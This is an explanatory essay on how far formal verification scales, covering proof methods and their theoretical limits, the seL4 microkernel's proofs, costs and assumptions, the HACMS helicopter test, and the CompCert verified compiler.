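# Formal verification of very large software systems and of simulations of the world: how feasible is it?

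## What a proof about a program or a simulation establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that a program or a model has a precisely stated property. Testing checks a program's results on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Engineers have used formal verification on compilers, cryptographic libraries, railway controls, flight software and operating-system kernels. The standard example is a small kernel named seL4.

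Most software has no such proof. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) looked for systems with both a proof and real users by searching the literature and circulating a questionnaire, and found just over thirty. They consider it settled that industry can use formal verification, but still open how large a system it can handle, what training it requires and how much it costs. Those questions are harder for programs of millions of lines, and harder still for simulations of the physical or social world.

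### The midpoint of two numbers

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Each round computes the midpoint of two positions, lo and hi, usually with the line `mid = (lo + hi) / 2`, rounded down to a whole number. That line is the implementation. The specification states precisely what the line must achieve: lo ≤ mid ≤ hi whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi.

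The proof starts from lo ≤ hi, which means lo + hi is at least 2·lo and at most 2·hi. Halving the sum gives a number between lo and hi, and rounding down cannot take it below lo because lo is a whole number. If this proof were written out in full, it would pass a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic.

The line can fail on a real machine because an ordinary 32-bit signed integer can't hold a value larger than 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If lo and hi are both 1.5 billion, their sum should be 3 billion, but typical hardware wraps around by subtracting 2³², which gives −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, so the program looks for a list entry at a negative position. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that this fault remained for two decades in a textbook binary search that the computer scientist Jon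 Bentley had proved correct and then tested, and for about nine years in Bloch's own version for the standard Java library. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote.

Bentley's argument holds for ideal integers, which have no largest member, but the program ran on machine integers, which do. Under a 32-bit model of arithmetic the theorem is false, and no sound checker could accept a proof of it. The repaired line `mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2` is provable under that model because, with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference is at most hi, so it fits in 32 bits, and adding half of it to lo never exceeds hi. The proof needs the condition 0 ≤ lo, since the subtraction overflows when lo is −2 billion and hi is 2 billion.

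The rules of the programming language are also part of the model. Bloch's first repair for C was unreliable because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out. *Software is infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. Almost the same one-line factorial function, applied to 30, returns the correct 33-digit answer in Haskell but 458,793,068,007,522,304 in OCaml, whose ordinary integers have a fixed width.

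Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one must also test it. He is right, though current tools would have caught this particular mistake. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, reproduces a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers x and y subject to an upper limit u. Its specification uses ideal integers and defines the answer as x + y if that is at most u, and u otherwise. The code cannot compute x + y and then compare it with u, because the sum might wrap around. Instead, it returns u if y alone reaches the limit. Otherwise it compares x with u − y and adds only if the total will be below u. Dafny accepts the routine only after checking that the 64-bit code meets the ideal-integer specification, so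 a programmer cannot overlook the difference between the two kinds of number, as Bentley did.

### What a proof takes on faith

The trusted base is everything that a proof assumes to be correct: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and any stated assumptions. It is usually larger than people expect. Huang and colleagues compile "verification profiles" that list every piece of software a proof depends on and whether that piece has its own proof. The profile for HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, includes one verified compiler, but the verifier, the translator that produces the C code, the C library and the Linux operating system all lack proofs. For Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine, the proof depends on Microsoft's own compiler and on Windows.

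A theorem prover can itself be verified, but that proof then depends on whatever checks it. Milawa is a theorem prover built in layers, each verified by the layer beneath, and its developers proved the bottom layer sound in a different prover, HOL4, which nobody had verified. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of any useful strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the chain has to end in something that people trust for other reasons. This is usually a small checker that many people have used and read, though even such checkers have had flaws.

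The specification is a weaker point than the checker, because every project writes a new specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying zero-knowledge proof systems (a cryptographic technique), counts the wording of the theorem as part of the trusted base, because a checker will accept a proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem even though that proof establishes nothing. Suppose the midpoint specification mistakenly required both lo < hi and hi < lo at the start. No input meets that condition, so every program would satisfy the specification, and the checker would accept a proof that it does.

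### Four families of method

Verification tools fall into four broad families, which differ mostly in how much human work they require and how often they report errors in correct code.

Model checking automatically searches every state that a finite model can reach for one that violates a given property. A state is an assignment of values to all the model's variables. If the search finds a violation, it outputs the path that led there, which makes the fault easy to study. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds of the model. People still have to build the model and state the property.

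A program can have too many states to check one by one. In Tripakis's (2019) lecture notes in *Formal System Modeling*, ten processes running in parallel with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combined states, and twenty such processes have 10²⁰. Data adds even more, since one 32-bit variable has 2³² possible values and ten of them have 2³²⁰ combined states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A machine that checked a billion states per second would need around 10⁸⁷ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Tripakis calls this state explosion the number one problem in formal verification.

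Tool builders handle the huge number of possible states by grouping states and simplifying the model. In the early 1990s researchers verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states this way. However, simplification can cause false alarms. Huang and colleagues describe a model that replaces every integer with false if it is zero and true otherwise. The values 1 and 2 both become true, so the tool may report that two variables are equal when they never are, and someone then has to refine the model. Tools can also search only to a fixed depth, but D'Silva, Kroening and Weissenbacher (2008) point out in *A Survey of Automated Techniques for Formal Software Verification* that this misses any bug that takes more steps to appear.

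Abstract interpretation analyzes a program's text using coarse descriptions of values instead of exact numbers, chosen to always cover everything the program could do. In the simplest version, the descriptions are positive, negative, zero and unknown. For example, adding two positive values gives a positive, but subtracting one from the other gives unknown. Industrial tools mostly use finer descriptions, such as ranges of numbers.

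Suppose a program sets x to 6 and y to 3 and then divides by x − y. An analysis that tracks only the signs of values cannot determine whether x − y is zero, so it issues a warning even though the division is safe. An analysis that tracks only whether values are odd or even proves the division safe, because an even number minus an odd one is odd and therefore not zero. Neither description of the values is better in general, and much of the expert work in this family of methods goes into finding descriptions that suit a given kind of program. The person who runs the tool writes few or no annotations but may have to sort through a long list of warnings. Because the descriptions cover every possible value, the absence of a warning proves that the program is free of the class of error being checked. A tool that tracked only some of the possible values would produce fewer false alarms but could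 not provide this guarantee.

In the third family, programmers annotate their code and an automatic solver checks the annotations. These are mostly contracts, which consist of a precondition that must hold when a routine starts and a postcondition that must hold when it ends. In the underlying logic, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, {P} A {Q} means that if P holds before the code A runs, then Q holds afterwards. The logic has rules for combining small claims into larger ones. For instance, {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together imply {P} A; B {R}, where A; B means A followed by B. A tool translates the code and its contracts into logical formulas and passes them to the solver, which searches for a counterexample and reports success if it can show that none exists.

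Solvers can fail to prove statements that look obvious. One user interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues had a routine that multiplies a non-negative price by a percentage between 0 and 100 and divides by 100. Dafny could not prove that the result is non-negative until the programmer added a hint that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. The contract was also weak, since a routine that always returned zero would have met it. Programmers cannot tell from the error message whether the code is wrong or the solver has failed to prove a true statement. One interviewee remembered needing 50 assertions at a single point in a proof. Mugnier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the proof text was up to ten times as long as the code. A small change to the code or a new version of the solver can also break these proofs, and one participant described having to redo finished proofs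 as "soul crushing".

Interactive proof takes the most human effort and applies most widely. The user writes the argument in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, and the assistant checks each step and displays what remains to be proved. This display is an advantage over Dafny, whose users have to guess what the solver has already established. There are no false alarms in the ordinary sense, because the assistant issues no warnings about the program. Writing the proofs used to take a great deal of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, estimated from the seL4 figures that each line of code had required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day.

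Kleppmann expected AI to take over this labour because a language model's mistakes do no harm when a checker rejects every invalid proof. Within a year there was strong evidence for that. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a verification of xv6, a small operating-system kernel used in teaching, for which AI agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq. The whole effort took 102 days. About 446,000 of those lines prove individual functions of the kernel, and a reader can skip nearly all of them because Rocq checks them. People still have to read the top-level theorem and the definitions it uses. So the human work in interactive proof has shifted from writing proofs to judging specifications, much as Kleppmann predicted.

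### Why no tool can verify every program

None of these methods is fully automatic, accurate and universal at once, because of Rice's theorem. By this theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. The property must concern what the program computes rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

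The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can answer it in all cases. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

No tool can tell, for every program, whether it squares its input, because such a tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program a and input i, we can build a new program that receives a number n, runs a on i, and then returns n². The new program squares its input exactly when a stops on i, so we could use the tool to find out whether a stops on i. The same construction works for almost anything one might want to verify.

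In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato extended the theorem to verification tools as people actually build them. Their verifier takes a program and a claim and always returns either "true" or "don't know". They proved that such a verifier can confirm every true claim without ever approving a false one only if the claims are trivial. They also proved that when there are infinitely many possible claims, finding a correct one is strictly harder than checking a given one.

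Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could escape the theorem by enumerating their states. But ten 32-bit integers alone have 2³²⁰ states, which is far too many to enumerate in practice. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay based on a conference talk, explains that in general nobody can find out what a program does within n steps appreciably faster than by running it for n steps.

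The essay also gives an example of a tiny program that is hard to verify. It is about ten lines long, uses little beyond subtraction and comparison, and searches for two primes that add up to a given even number. With integers of unlimited size, it can crash only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for some 270 years when the essay appeared. The part of the program that recognises primes is correct and simple to specify, but this does not make the whole program any easier to verify. The essay concludes that a program's correctness does not decompose into the correctness of its parts, and cites a 2005 result that splitting a system of finite-state machines into modules probably does not make verification tractable in general.

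These results concern the worst case, over all programs and all ways of combining modules. They would be bad news for very large software if they also held for the programs people write. But programmers ordinarily have some reason to believe that their code works, and that reason is the beginning of a proof. They can also choose modules whose contracts are simple enough to reason with. The essay observes that people who prove software correct write the program and the proof together, often restricting the program severely to make a proof possible. Rice's theorem rules out a machine that can decide whether any given program is correct, but it does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct or having a machine check the finished proof, which is a routine task. How burdensome the restrictions become as programs grow is an empirical question.

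### Verification and validation

Verification compares a program with its specification. Validation compares a specification or a model with what people want or with how the world behaves, which takes observation and judgement as well as logic. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained*, an essay by a practitioner, argues that a program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. It lists three assumptions that remain after a successful proof: that the specification matches the idea behind it, that the checker catches any error in the proof, and that the model captures every real event that affects the program, from faulty arithmetic in a processor to a ship's anchor cutting a cable.

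Bernardi and colleagues describe a case where the first of these assumptions failed. In 2018 it emerged that many women in England had not been invited to their final routine breast-cancer screening. An inquiry traced this to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it. A proof that the software followed the system's own definition would have succeeded without preventing the error.

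For ordinary programs, validating the model of the machine is manageable because manufacturers design processors to follow a published description and test them against it, and millions of programs rely on the result. Simulations are harder to validate because nobody built the atmosphere or an economy to follow a published description. Huang and colleagues show a small model in Simulink, an engineering tool, that computes an object's acceleration from the force on it by Newton's second law, then adds up acceleration to get speed and speed to get position. One could prove that the code performs these steps without overflow, and even that its answer stays within a stated distance of the exact solution. But checking that the force in the model matches the force on the real object, including friction and gusts of wind, requires measurement. The mismatch between model and machine that spoiled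 Bentley's proof can be fixed by writing down the correct rules of 32-bit arithmetic, but no such list of rules exists for most of the world.

### Three measures of scale

Claims about large verified systems are easy to misread unless they state how big the system is, how strong the proved property is, and what the proof assumes. Some entries in the survey by Huang and colleagues show why the number of lines of code alone is not enough.

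| System | Thousands of lines | Properties proved | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark, a web browser | 976 | security | 0.83 |
| Software of the C-130J transport aircraft | 350 | functional correctness | not available |
| iFACTS, British air traffic control | 250 | no run-time exceptions, functional correctness, memory safety | over 50 |
| Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station | 150 | functional correctness | 250 |
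| HACL*, a cryptographic library | 31 | security, functional correctness, memory safety | under 1 |

Quark has the most lines but took almost the least effort, because its proof covers only a small core that the rest of the browser has to go through. The remaining code, nearly all of the total, has no proof. A fair comparison of size therefore counts the lines that the proof covers and lists the others separately. Effort per line varies too much to serve as a rule of thumb. The Sizewell figures come to 600 lines per person-year and the HACL* figures to more than 31,000, but the two projects involved different kinds of code and different tools.

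The properties proved about a program range in strength from the absence of a single kind of error, such as division by zero, to functional correctness, which means that the program does everything its full specification requires and nothing that contradicts it. Security properties, such as preventing one program from reading another's data, fall in between and vary widely. Stronger properties need longer specifications, which leave more room for mistakes that only validation can find.

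Assumptions are the hardest of the three to express as a number, so they have to be listed, including which compiler, hardware and checker the proof relies on and which parts it leaves out. The same measures apply to simulations with some adjustment. Size is the number of quantities the model tracks and how they interact. Strength can range from a proof that the code never crashes to a proved bound on the error of the computed answer. The assumptions include every physical law, starting value and estimated parameter that the modellers put in.

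## The seL4 operating-system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault there can corrupt everything else on the machine, so the kernel is an obvious place to start verification. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel keeps only what has to be privileged, such as threads, memory protection and message passing, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales wrote seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and proved nearly all of the C correct. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for the Isabelle proof assistant.

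In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described their proof as the first of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. A similar project at UCLA in the late 1970s finished a fifth of its proofs in five person-years, and the simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower. seL4 can send a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, close to the 206 of a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly, though the team verified this fast path only later. The team completed the original proof on 29 July 2009, when, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, it removed the last "sorry", the word that Isabelle accepts in place of a missing proof.

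### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next.

The abstract specification has 4,900 lines and defines what each operation does but not how. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. The executable specification has 13,000 lines and defines how each operation works. Its scheduler checks the priority levels from highest to lowest and picks the first ready thread. The developers wrote this version as a prototype in Haskell, ran it on simulated hardware, and translated it automatically into Isabelle. The C code, which they wrote by hand for speed, does the same job with pointers, arrays and packed bits.

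Refinement means that the more detailed version never does anything that the simpler one forbids. The executable version of the scheduler meets this condition because it checks that a thread is ready before switching to it and runs the idle thread if it finds none ready. The abstract version allows both choices. A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would also satisfy the abstract specification. The rule that higher priorities go first appears only in the executable specification, so anyone who relies on that rule has to read this longer document.

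To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team defined a relation R between detailed and abstract states. Suppose R holds between a detailed state s and an abstract state σ, and the detailed kernel can step from s to s′. The team then had to show that the abstract kernel can step from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If this holds for every possible step and R holds at the start, then by induction the abstract specification allows every run of the kernel. The team proved this once between the abstract and executable specifications and once between the executable specification and the C code. Together these results imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. The model lets user programs make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

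Refinement makes later proofs easier, because many properties that hold for the short abstract specification also hold for the C code. Secrecy needs more care, because a specification that lets any ready thread run also permits a kernel that chooses the thread based on a secret. An observer could then infer the secret from the order in which threads run.

A proof about C code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may interpret C differently from the proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed the need to trust GCC. A set of automatic tools takes the machine code that GCC produced for seL4 and proves that it matches the meaning given to the C code in the Isabelle proof. This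 checks a single compilation, whereas a verified compiler has a proof that covers every program it compiles. Some of these tools give weaker assurance than Isabelle.

### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that is true before and after every kernel operation. The kernel keeps the threads that are waiting to run in doubly linked lists, where each entry records both the next entry and the previous one. One invariant is that if the entry after A is B, then the entry before B is A. To insert C between A and B, the kernel must set four links one at a time, and the invariant is false until it sets the last one. The proof must show that the invariant is true again when the operation ends, and that no other kernel code damages the list by writing to the same memory.

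A harder case is the reuse of memory. Programs act on kernel objects through capabilities, which are references with rights attached, and the kernel records in a tree which capability came from which. Before it reuses a block of memory, it has to be sure that nothing anywhere still refers to an object in that block. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel only checks whether the capability for the block has any children in the tree. Three invariants make this check sufficient:

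- Every object that refers to other objects has a capability pointing to it.
- Any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.
- If one object refers to another, the second can lead the kernel back to the first.

If the block's capability has no children, the first two invariants imply that no object in the block refers to anything else. The third implies that nothing else refers to those objects either, because they would then have to refer back. Testing one pointer is therefore enough to rule out such references anywhere in memory.

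The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another, and this took 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications. Testing and use in student projects had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. NICTA (2009) counted about 300 more in the design and the specification. Most of the C defects were simple. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero instead. Such mistakes could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

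### What the proof cost

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and the formal model of C | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C refines the executable specification | just under 3 |

Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day for each line of C includes the nine person-years spent on reusable tools. The kernel-specific proof alone took a little over a quarter of a person-day per line. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives a higher total of 25 person-years for the original project, because it includes exploratory work that the team later discarded, and estimates eight to ten person-years for a repeat.

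Whether this is expensive depends on the alternative. Klein puts the kernel-specific work at under $350 per line, compared with a quoted $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification that gives less assurance. He concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the verified kernel cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded software.

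The effort needed to verify later changes depended much more on what they affected than on how long they were. Small optimisations took little effort to re-verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took one and a half to two person-years of proof. Adding a new kind of capability, which the kernel creates during a message and deletes after a single use, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions about capabilities that the rest of the kernel relied on.

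This is a problem for verifying large programs whose parts depend closely on one another, because each new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the others. For this reason, Klein considers microkernels unusually hard to verify for their size and expects application code to be easier per line.

The proofs have also kept growing, from 480,000 lines in 2014 to well over a million, according to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*. The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, so there are roughly a hundred lines of proof per line of code, up from 23 in 2009. Because the kernel has grown little since then, most of the new proof must concern additional properties and processor types.

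### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel in the right state.
- The processor behaves as its formal model predicts. Faulty chips and physical tampering are outside the proof.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations.
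- The team has correctly identified the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. It proved those conditions, but Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete.
- No device overwrites the kernel. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers have to be trusted or verified.
- Secrets do not leak through channels that the model omits. The foundation says outright that this one is false, because programs can infer secrets from how long operations take.

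Recent faults have turned up in these areas and in versions without proofs. Release 14.0.0, in November 2025, fixed a crash in the x86 virtualisation code, which had no proof. The fault had been present since version 4.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). A fault that the developers fixed in July 2026 is more instructive because it affected 32-bit Arm, the processor family with the most complete proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains that a program could make the kernel perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, which could crash it. The proofs assume correct cache management, so they did not rule this out. Later in 2026 the developers audited the unproved code and fixed further issues, some of them reported by Anthropic.

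### Which versions have proofs

Only particular versions of seL4 are verified. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows how much the proofs differ between processors. In 2026 the Foundation also announced proofs of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm and of functional correctness for the real-time version on RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof down to machine code on RISC-V dates from 2021 (Heiser, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*).

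| Version | C code correct | Security properties | Machine code correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | integrity, confidentiality | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | integrity, confidentiality | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | integrity, confidentiality (2026) | none listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, except the fast message path | none listed | no |
| Real-time version on RISC-V | yes (2026) | none listed | none listed |
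| Real-time version on 64-bit Arm | in progress | none listed | none listed |
| Any version using several cores | no | no | no |

Even within one processor family, the proofs apply only to specific configurations. On 32-bit Arm, for instance, the full set of proofs covers one board with floating-point support and virtualisation switched off.

The lack of a multicore proof is the largest gap, since nearly all modern processors have several cores. The original team avoided most of the difficulty of concurrency by running the kernel on one core with interrupts mostly disabled, so no other code could read a linked list while the kernel was partway through updating it. A second core running kernel code could read the list at that point, and the proof would have to cover every possible interleaving of the two cores' steps.

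Researchers are trying to avoid that problem too. Heiser says work is in progress on a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel with separate resources. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe another approach, a prototype by the American research organisation Riverside Research that keeps the kernel on one core and forwards requests from the other cores to it. Its developers had only a preliminary idea of how to prove it correct. So 17 years after the first proof, multicore seL4 remains unverified, even though the kernel is tiny by commercial standards.

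### Klein's plan for a million lines

Klein thought it infeasible to verify the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines of code, even well-structured ones. He proposed proving one important property of such a system instead, and arranging the system so that most of its code could not affect that property.

The designer chooses the property and divides the system so that as little code as possible could violate it. The next steps are a detailed design, which assigns capabilities to each part, and a proof that this design enforces the property whatever the untrusted parts do. The proof shows which components have to behave in a particular way. Only these need proofs of their own code, because the kernel's security theorems imply that no program can gain more authority than the access policy allows or change another program's data without permission.

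Klein's example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. No information may pass between the networks through the device. The routing software is a copy of Linux with about a million lines of code, and Klein assumes that it may be hostile. Each copy can reach only one network. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys the current copy, wipes the storage it used and starts a new one for the other network. The manager has about 2,000 lines of C, and together with the kernel it makes up around 1% of the code. The device was running when Klein described it, but parts of the security argument were still unproved, including the link between the simplified security model and the actual distribution of capabilities.

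### The helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional attackers broke into the original version and gained enough control that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

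*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, then did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter's mission computer. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera, and a separate computer flies the aircraft. The engineers first moved the existing Linux software into a virtual machine on seL4. This step alone added no security. They then split the software into isolated parts and rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine.

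Most of this code had no proof of correctness. The proofs covered the kernel and its isolation properties. A tool generated further proofs that the assignment of capabilities matched the planned architecture and that the code for one kind of message between components was correct. The proof for the program that sets up the system at startup covered only a detailed model of that program. The last step, from the architecture to the security of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument.

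The attackers then received all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. The attackers could not get out of the virtual machine. From there they could at most send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

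The sharp contrast with 2013 does not isolate the effect of the proofs, because the new version also had a better architecture and safer code. A careful but unverified microkernel might have survived the same flight. The proof adds assurance against kernel faults that these attackers did not find. Klein and colleagues say that the failed attacks do not prove security, only that the scenario is realistic. In 2021, DARPA publicly invited participants at the DEF CON hacking conference to take over a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

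### Does isolation verify a large system?

Isolation makes it possible to verify a property of a large system without verifying most of its code. On the helicopter, the claim that the camera software cannot issue flight commands does not depend on how many bugs Linux has. Isolation does not help to show that the camera software recognises a landing site correctly. The same limit applies to the Quark browser, since nobody proved that it displays web pages correctly.

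This is often a good trade-off for security, because the worst outcomes come from one part of a system interfering with another. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the method can express only properties that the architecture enforces, and it loses its value if the architecture changes while the system runs, or if the property depends on too many or very large trusted components. A hospital's prescribing software could be perfectly isolated and still recommend the wrong dose. To rule that out, someone would have to verify the code that calculates the dose, however long it is.

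Heiser, who helped create seL4, now wants to verify the components as well. He thinks the manual effort behind the kernel proof is justified only for something that many systems will reuse. For the rest he proposes very small modules, each isolated by seL4 and simple enough for automatic tools to verify. He wants them small because he believes verification effort grows with the square of a specification's size. LionsOS, his group's operating system for embedded devices, follows this plan. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver, and most components have fewer than 500 lines. He expects a comprehensive verification of LionsOS in 2027, although the evidence he cites that its components can be verified automatically comes from "initial explorations".

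Verifying small modules still requires accurate models. A driver can be correct only relative to a description of its device, and a researcher from Heiser's university warned at the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit that manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. The researcher's group now derives its device descriptions from the hardware design, which is possible because its chip is open-source. Proofs of separate modules also do not show that the modules work together correctly. LionsOS makes this easier to check by fixing in advance which modules may communicate. This suits a car or a payment terminal better than a general-purpose computer, whose users often install new software.

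## The CompCert compiler and systems assembled from verified parts

The seL4 team removed the need to trust GCC by checking the machine code of one program. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues instead verified a whole compiler, CompCert, which turns C into assembly code. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy argues that compiler bugs matter more for verified software than for tested software, because testing runs the compiled program and can catch the compiler's mistakes, while a proof about the source code cannot. Makers of safety-critical software dealt with this by switching off all optimisation and reviewing the assembly code by hand, which was expensive and made the programs slower.

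### What the theorem guarantees

CompCert's theorem is about a program's observable behaviour, which consists of the inputs and outputs it performs and whether it stops, runs forever, or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading outside an array.

The simplest requirement would be that the compiled program C has exactly the same behaviours as the source program S. Leroy considers this too strong. The C language often lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, so C may have fewer behaviours than S. An optimiser may also delete a division whose result the program never uses. If the divisor is zero, S goes wrong and C does not. Leroy therefore uses a weaker requirement as the definition of semantic preservation:

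If S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.

So if someone proves that S meets a specification of its observable behaviour, C meets it too. But if S can go wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about C. CompCert may also refuse to compile a program. A compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people need.

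### How the proofs of the passes combine

The 2009 version translates a program in 14 passes, using eight intermediate languages. Each language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do. Suppose one pass turns program S into program I, and the next turns program I into program C. If S cannot go wrong, then program I cannot either, so the theorem for the second pass applies. Every behaviour of C is then a behaviour of program I, and therefore of S. This let the team prove each pass separately, in 1,500 to 3,000 lines, and combine the results with almost no further work.

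To prove a pass correct, the team related the states of the original program to those of the translated one, much as in the seL4 refinement proof. But CompCert's proofs work in the opposite direction, matching each step of the original program with steps of the translated one. This is easier, and it is enough because the languages are deterministic, so if the translated program has one correct behaviour, it has no others.

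Register allocation is an example. Before this pass, a program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers. The pass assigns each variable r a location φ(r), which is either a register or a slot in memory. If a program computes a = x + 1, then b = 2·a, and returns b, it never reads a after computing b, so a and b can share a register.

The obvious relation between the two versions is that every variable has the same value as its location. This is false once the program has computed b, because a's register now holds b. The correct relation requires equality only for live variables, which are those whose current value the program may still read:

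R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every variable r that is live at this point,

where R gives the values of the variables and R′ the contents of the locations. With this relation, Leroy found the rest of the proof routine.

The algorithm that chooses the locations is unverified, but a small verified checker examines its output for conflicts, such as two variables that share a location while both are live. If the checker finds a conflict, compilation stops. This approach is as trustworthy as verifying the algorithm itself, and the proof is much easier.

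The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14% of those lines define the compiler itself, 10% define the languages, and 76% are proof. That is five to six lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 23 for seL4 in 2009. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the team wrote CompCert in Rocq's own compact functional language, in which programs are easier to reason about than in C. By 2011 the totals had risen to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*, 2011). The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018.

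In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, CompCert's code ran 12% slower than code GCC compiled at its second optimisation level. This slowdown is acceptable for much critical software, and aircraft manufacturers have taken an interest in CompCert. Developers also adapted the seL4 kernel so that CompCert could compile it, but *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports that the resulting code was too slow.

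### Testing CompCert with random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the most informative test of CompCert's proof. The researchers built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, they could be fairly sure that the compiler that produced it was at fault. This works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler.

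Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

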